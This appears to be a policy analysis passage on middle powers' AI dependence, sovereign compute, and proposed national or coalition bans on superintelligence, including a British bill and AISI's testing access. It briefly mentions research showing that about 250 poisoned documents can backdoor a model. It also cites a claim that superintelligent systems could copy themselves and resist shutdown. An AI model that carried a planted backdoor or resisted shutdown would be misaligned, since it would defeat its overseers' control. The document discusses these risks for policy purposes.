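Deals can still reduce the first two risks, and they give the supplier more to lose from a cut-off. A developer with large data centres and many customers in Australia has more reason to lobby Washington on Australia's behalf. Some Australians want more protection. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* proposes that foreign companies reserve part of their local computing capacity for Australia, and that the country build a model it owns and runs. The reserved capacity looks like the better option, because Australia could run any open-weight model on it.

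### Partial control, hedging and the Chinese option

Brookings recommends that middle powers control some layers of AI production and rely on other countries for the rest. They would share the cost of computing power and large training runs, but each would decide how to use the results. It also recommends concentrating on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and similar systems, where buyers care who operates the technology and may reject a cheaper Chinese product. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing on price would probably fail.

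Governments would support this plan by promising to buy from one another's companies. A Japanese supplier of hospital robots, for example, could then borrow against future European orders. But Brookings estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Partial control is therefore cheaper than reaching the frontier only if governments limit themselves to a few layers.

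Chatham House describes four strategies, which countries can combine. A country can specialise, as the Netherlands has with lithography, but it has to guess which products AI will need in ten years. It can align with one great power, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered the United States money and energy in return for chips and models. This is quick, but leaves the country with few alternatives if relations worsen. It can share costs and negotiate jointly with other countries, as EU members try to do, but this works only if they trust one another enough. Or it can hedge by using several suppliers, which Chatham House thinks suits Japan and Singapore because they have the expertise to make different systems work together.

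Hedging may become harder if Washington demands exclusivity. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, for securing AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft American letter under which recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft was probably aimed at a rival Chinese organisation, but it did not mention China, so it might also apply to a joint European-Japanese project. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it.

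Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States could become overwhelmingly powerful as a result. In his plan, middle powers would help the United States compete with China by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. In return, they would expect equal access to American AI. If the United States still refused access, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that few politicians would consider this today.

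Davidson suggests that allies might later demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. They could also ask the United States to design superintelligence that refuses to overpower other countries, but he sees a serious problem with this, because a truly binding promise would require the United States to hand power permanently to AI. He also warns that stronger middle powers could make war more likely and intensify the race to build dangerous technology.

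Davidson is right that an ally with no alternative has little bargaining power. But his plan has another difficulty, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose chip industries the United States could least afford to lose, also rely most on American protection, which Taiwan needs against China itself. Brazil could more credibly threaten to turn to China, but the United States would lose much less if it did. American rules on foreign products would probably stop ASML from selling its best machines to China long before the Dutch government finished negotiating.

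### Would closer ties deepen the dependence?

*Forging a Pax Silica* (Leicht) proposes a bargain in which countries such as Germany make industrial components with the help of American AI and get access to frontier models in exchange. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that this would destroy the bargaining power it is supposed to create. To be useful in a factory, a model would need access to the company's designs, trade secrets, contracts and profit margins. The company would gradually rebuild its work around one model and the American cloud service it runs on, until leaving became too expensive. The supplier could then take most of the profit.

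Caffarra does not expect contracts to prevent this, because circumstances change and long-term promises are hard to enforce. She points to European firms that built businesses on American app stores and search engines. These firms believed the platforms needed them, but there were two big app stores and about two million apps.

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo are less pessimistic about manufacturing. They argue that developers will struggle to profit from what models learn in a factory if the manufacturer keeps full control of its data, as a maker of machine tools could. Brookings describes one way to keep that control, federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model, so the raw data never leaves the plant.

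The reply works for a company that can still change models. It is less convincing for one that buys a model, cloud storage and software agents as a single package, which is how EuroStack says suppliers increasingly sell them. Caffarra probably understates how useful contracts are, since companies routinely enforce them in court. But her warning is a good reason for a manufacturer to test a second model regularly and keep its records in a format that other software can read. Even Leicht concedes that closer integration is imperfect. According to Reed's summary of their interview, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild its own industry and cut its partners out.

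### Running models at home

A country can make any of these bargains from a stronger position if it can run a good open-weight model on its own hardware. Suppose a government buys 10,000 Blackwell chips. At Leicht's price of up to $100,000 each, including the building, they would cost about $1 billion. They would draw around 18 megawatts, which would cost about $13 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the chips lasted five years, the total would be about $213 million a year before staff and repairs.

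The system could serve about 216,000 officials for roughly $1,000 each per year if each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second and stood idle half the time, and each official used two million tokens a day. These usage figures are invented, and heavy use of AI agents could raise the cost several times over, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of reaching the frontier.

The government would then be safe from a sudden cut-off, a price rise or a foreign company reading its questions. It would usually give up little outside cyber defence, as AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* also argues.

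Some risks would remain. A downloaded model may contain hidden weaknesses planted during training. The Strategist's *Australia’s copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* cites research showing that 250 malicious documents can be enough to create one in a model of any size. Models from China may also censor some subjects. The chips will wear out, and their replacements will come from an American company.

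Countries that prefer to rent the hardware may struggle to find any. According to ICLE's *AI and the European Union’s Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), large developers have booked much of the capacity for years ahead, so smaller European buyers have to accept the going price. ICLE, which receives money from companies on both sides of such debates, also points out that a fully European cloud provider can face foreign legal demands, as the French company OVH did in Canada.

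A country with engineers who can run and adapt models at home can also more easily try to build one later. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that Europe needs "AI latency" more than AI sovereignty. The term comes from nuclear policy, where a latent power has no bomb but could build one fairly quickly. Latency would be harder to maintain in AI, because the frontier moves much faster than bomb design.

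### Who has assets and who has almost none?

Brause and Mulani compare 12 countries and blocs by how much control they have over AI and how well they could cope with a shock. They place South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates just below the United States and China. The EU as a whole and Britain are starting to reduce their dependence, while Israel, Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent. The ranking measures self-reliance more than bargaining power. Australia, for example, scores poorly but has land and energy that American companies want.

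Germany may have more bargaining power than its reputation suggests. Zeiss makes all the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and Trumpf supplies the lasers, though most writers mention Germany's industrial data instead. Taiwan has the most important asset, TSMC, but few places would be hurt more by a quarrel with Washington. Other suppliers could replace the energy that Canada and Norway offer, and Britain's excellent researchers are free to move to California.

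A country such as Portugal or New Zealand has almost nothing that an AI developer could not find elsewhere. Portugal can contribute to the EU's buying power and share in any deal the EU makes. New Zealand would have to rely on its friendship with larger allies, contracts with more than one supplier and its own copies of open-weight models.

These assets would be worth more together, but nobody has yet tried the kind of bargaining coalition guywj proposes. One reason may be that Washington could make separate deals with the most important members, which Stanford FSI also sees as a threat to any independent alternative. The Netherlands and South Korea could probably get good terms alone. The countries with little to offer need the coalition most, so they would have to give the stronger members a reason to stay, such as guaranteed orders or help paying to diversify away from American parts.

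## What changes if a country stops deliberately?

A country that could build frontier models but decides not to will lose what other countries lose by not having them, plus whatever its existing developers were bringing in. In return, it might make a dangerous race slightly less crowded or persuade others to stop. Stopping alone would probably do little to achieve either, because the leading developers are elsewhere. A country that promised to stop if others did would give up much less, but the promise would matter only if the United States and China eventually joined. A bill in the British Parliament would come close to requiring Britain to stop alone.

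### What the British bill would ban

In September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills like this very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

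ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by disabling or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Nobody has built such a system, so Britain would lose nothing today by banning it alone. But the bill would also ban steps towards it. One is automated AI research, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage. Another is work designed to make a model materially better at attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous weapons on its own. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

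Frontier developers already do much of this, since they use AI heavily in their own research and their new general-purpose models keep getting better at hacking. A company would therefore struggle to train a competitive frontier model in Britain without risking prosecution. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that rules aimed only at the most powerful systems would let specialised AI thrive. That is probably true of software that reads medical scans, but a British rival to Claude would struggle to grow.

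The draft applies to work only if a substantial part of its technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in Britain. A British bank could keep using American models, and a laboratory could escape the ban by moving the work abroad.

### Who would give something up?

Portugal has no leading AI laboratory. If it passed the same law, it would lose the chance to start one, which it probably wouldn't have done anyway. It might also lose some investment from companies unsure how the law applied to them. Its decision would impress few other governments, because it had nothing to stop. Sweden, by contrast, had a nuclear weapons programme to give up before it became a leading advocate of disarmament.

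Britain has more to lose because it hosts Google DeepMind. The tax revenue is probably the smallest part of the loss. If the laboratory employed 2,000 people in Britain at an average salary of £250,000 (both numbers are invented) and all of them left the country, the government would lose roughly £285 million a year in income tax and national insurance, or about 0.02% of public spending. The researchers would be harder to replace. If Britain later reversed its decision, it could repeal the law in weeks but might need years to attract them back.

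Google could also move the work easily because it already has laboratories and data centres in the United States. One of Forethought's readers notes that DeepMind is still a British-registered company and suggests that Britain could take it over in an emergency. But the Dutch experience with Nexperia is discouraging. A government that seized DeepMind's London offices would not necessarily get the chips or the model weights, and it could not make the researchers stay.

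### The case for going first

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. He says AI scientists see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people, and that such systems could improve themselves, copy themselves and resist being shut down. If he is right about the danger, a national frontier programme would add another developer that might lose control of its models, and would give the others more reason to hurry.

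Stopping would also free resources, although how much depends on who was paying. South Korea could redirect the public money it spends on its model developers. Britain would save very little, because Google pays for DeepMind.

The third argument is that a government has more authority to ask others for a ban if it has already accepted one. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide treaty and to hold an international ministerial meeting on it every six months. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and a House of Commons committee is collecting evidence on how it could use that position to secure a convention on AI safety.

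In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker compared AI to embryo research. Britain settled the ethical rules early, after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, and the speaker said this became a competitive advantage. The comparison supports clear regulation more than a ban. Warnock's rules allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, so British scientists could keep working. The rules also protected British patients whatever other countries did, whereas a British ban on superintelligence would not protect Britain from a system built in California.

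### How much would a lone stop slow the race?

The formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gives a rough estimate. In it, a developer's speed depends on its research labour raised to the power 0.55. Suppose the London staff provide 30% of Google's research labour, which is again an invented figure. If they all stopped working on frontier models, Google would advance about 18% more slowly. If two-thirds of them carried on from another country, the slowdown would be about 6%. Anthropic and OpenAI would not slow down, and might hire some of the people who left.

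Leicht makes a similar argument about the United States in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay published on 31 March 2026. He says that if only the United States paused, computing power, capital and talent would eventually regroup elsewhere. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for developers. He expects politicians to pass the popular domestic ban first and put off the difficult treaty. He also likes some features of the present race, such as competition between private companies and democracies' control of most of the supply chain, and fears that development might restart without them.

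*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a pause is meant to buy time to make AI safer, and that it matters little who leads a race that probably ends in human extinction. It expects American security officials to oppose a unilateral American pause, and the president to either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this depends on a very specific prediction, that officials are strong enough to delay a popular ban but do not block it. He added that the AI companies' finances might not survive a pause.

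The reply is much weaker for Britain, because a British pause would barely delay frontier AI development, whereas an American one would at least stop the current leaders for a while. But Leicht's fear of upsetting a fairly favourable race also hardly applies to Britain, since a British ban would be too small to upset it.

Stopping early could also give away leverage like that which Israel used when it cancelled the Lavi, because a country that had already banned frontier development could offer only to keep the ban. For most middle powers this is a small loss, since other governments would offer little to stop a developer that is months behind. Britain's leverage also belongs partly to Google, which might not cooperate in a deal.

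### Does influence require a national frontier developer?

If a country needs its own frontier developer to have any say over AI, it loses that say when it deliberately stops development. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, told Fortune (2026) that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" and should make research and development a priority to keep even a tiny stake in AI. She evidently thinks a country can want both a ban on superintelligence and a stronger AI industry.

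Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best available test, because it has gained influence over models that no British company controls. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. For its joint test of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, AISI could use American closed models with their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do.

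Developers can refuse to let the institute test their models, however, and some have. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In March 2025 the institute's director said that companies had no legal duty to share their models but did so because they wanted to learn about dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

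That arrangement faltered in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI an early test, although it had given one to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies may have had little choice. On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. AISI's access therefore depends on the US government's permission as well as the companies' willingness.

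DeepMind's presence in London did not prevent any of this. It does not seem to have helped in June either. *Keir Starmer's Push for UK Access to Advanced AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that American officials refused a request that month from Keir Starmer, then prime minister, for an exemption from the restrictions on Anthropic's models. France lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else, despite having Mistral.

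DeepMind probably helps the AI Security Institute (AISI) in less direct ways. The two have a research agreement, and London has more people who understand frontier models because DeepMind is there. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI's work has depended on access to talent and voluntary cooperation. If DeepMind moved its frontier work to California, AISI might notice little change for a year or two and then find it harder to recruit. Nobody can measure this effect, because AISI has never operated without DeepMind nearby. The access that Japan's institute gets would be a useful comparison, since Japan hosts no comparable laboratory.

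A country can therefore have influence without a national developer. Companies could ignore AISI, but they listen to it because its tests are useful to them. However, its known successes concern flaws and safeguards. Persuading a company to fix a weakness is much easier than persuading it not to build the model, and there is no public sign that AISI has persuaded a company not to build one.

Parliament could replace goodwill with a legal right of access. The committee lists the lack of one among ten gaps in British law. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors enter a developer's British premises and test its systems. These powers would work best on DeepMind, but it could escape many of them by moving its frontier work abroad. A rule for every company that sells AI in Britain would also cover Anthropic and OpenAI. However, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects developers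 to enlist the American government against any foreign rule that becomes burdensome. He points to the European Union's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed several times. AISI might also lose some of the companies' goodwill if it became their regulator.

### Stopping on conditions

The ban in ControlAI's draft would take effect three months after becoming law, even if no other country did the same. According to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. A government could write such a condition into law.

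| Form of stop | When it begins | What the country can still offer others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Immediately | Only to keep the ban | The costs continue if nobody follows |
| Temporary, unless others join | Immediately | To renew the ban | Researchers may leave before it ends |
| Reciprocal | When named countries adopt the same limits | Its own stop | It may never begin |

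A country that pledges to stop developing frontier AI only if others do gives up almost nothing until the stop begins, which also makes it easy to pledge insincerely. The wait can be long. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several still have not. A country could reduce this problem by making its pledge depend only on the states that matter most, but for AI those are the United States and China, which are the hardest to persuade.

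Whether rival countries could agree to stop racing depends partly on their incentives. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will stop too. They reason that racing could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

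The difference is easier to see with invented scores. Suppose a state gets 10 if both stop, 3 if both race, and 0 if it stops while its rival races. If racing alone is worth 12, it should always race. If racing alone is worth only 6, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, stopping is better whenever the chance q that the rival stops satisfies:

10q > 6q + 3(1 − q)

This gives a q of more than about 43%. In the trust dilemma, good inspections could therefore change a state's decision by raising its confidence in its rival. A middle power's own ban would hardly affect that confidence, but its experts might help with the inspections. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is as dangerous to the winner as to everyone else. If leaders think the winner would be safe, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma again.

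Senator Bernie Sanders' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an American counterpart to the British bill. It includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, and the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence. If it passed, half of the condition for a reciprocal British ban would be met. It would first have to get past President Trump, whose administration favours rapid AI development.

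### Could middle powers force the issue together?

ControlAI and Conjecture, a London AI company, have proposed a way for middle powers to begin without the United States or China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts from the idea that a middle power can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. The usual alternative, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner will respect the middle power's sovereignty. The paper argues that most middle powers would do better to join together to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

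Members would accept inspections of their own AI development. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research outside the inspection system, all members would respond together, which would spread any retaliation among them. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

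The agreement would activate only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone. The population requirement is harder to meet, because the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together easily exceed 20% of GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Neither threshold depends on members' role in the chip supply chain, so a coalition without the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could meet both and still have little that American developers need.

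A middle power would give up much more by joining than by not building models. If the import restrictions covered ordinary access to Claude or GPT, members would impose on themselves the cut-off that many of them feared in June 2026. Their offices and cyber defenders would have to use members' own models or open-weight ones they had already downloaded, while attackers elsewhere used the newest models.

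In his January 2026 essay, Leicht praises the paper for admitting what an effective ban would require but calls the plan "an outright impossible sell". He argues that it offers no way to back out and that any member could gain a great deal by defecting. He also thinks governments short of money and influence would resent advice to spend both on a global mission, and that Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate them without their votes. He would rather safety campaigners helped middle powers defend themselves against criminals who use AI and manage AI's effects on jobs. But he accepts that countries with important positions in the chip industry have real leverage over AI development, even if using it would be "economically suicidal".

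Defenders of the plan reply that it could include heavy penalties for leaving, and that a government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to destroy its country or put it permanently under American control. This is plausible, but few governments expect either outcome yet, and the plan has to work early. Its supporters concede that once a superpower thinks it is close to superintelligence, even complete economic isolation may not stop it. The remaining threat would be force, and it is hard to imagine Japan or Germany, which American troops help defend, attacking American data centres.

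*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite approach. The United States and China would lead the agreement, check each other's compliance and form the council that governs it. The countries that must stop would therefore be in charge, but the proposal offers no way to make them start the agreement. Other states might join the council later if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands could make a good case for joining because of ASML, without having built a frontier model.
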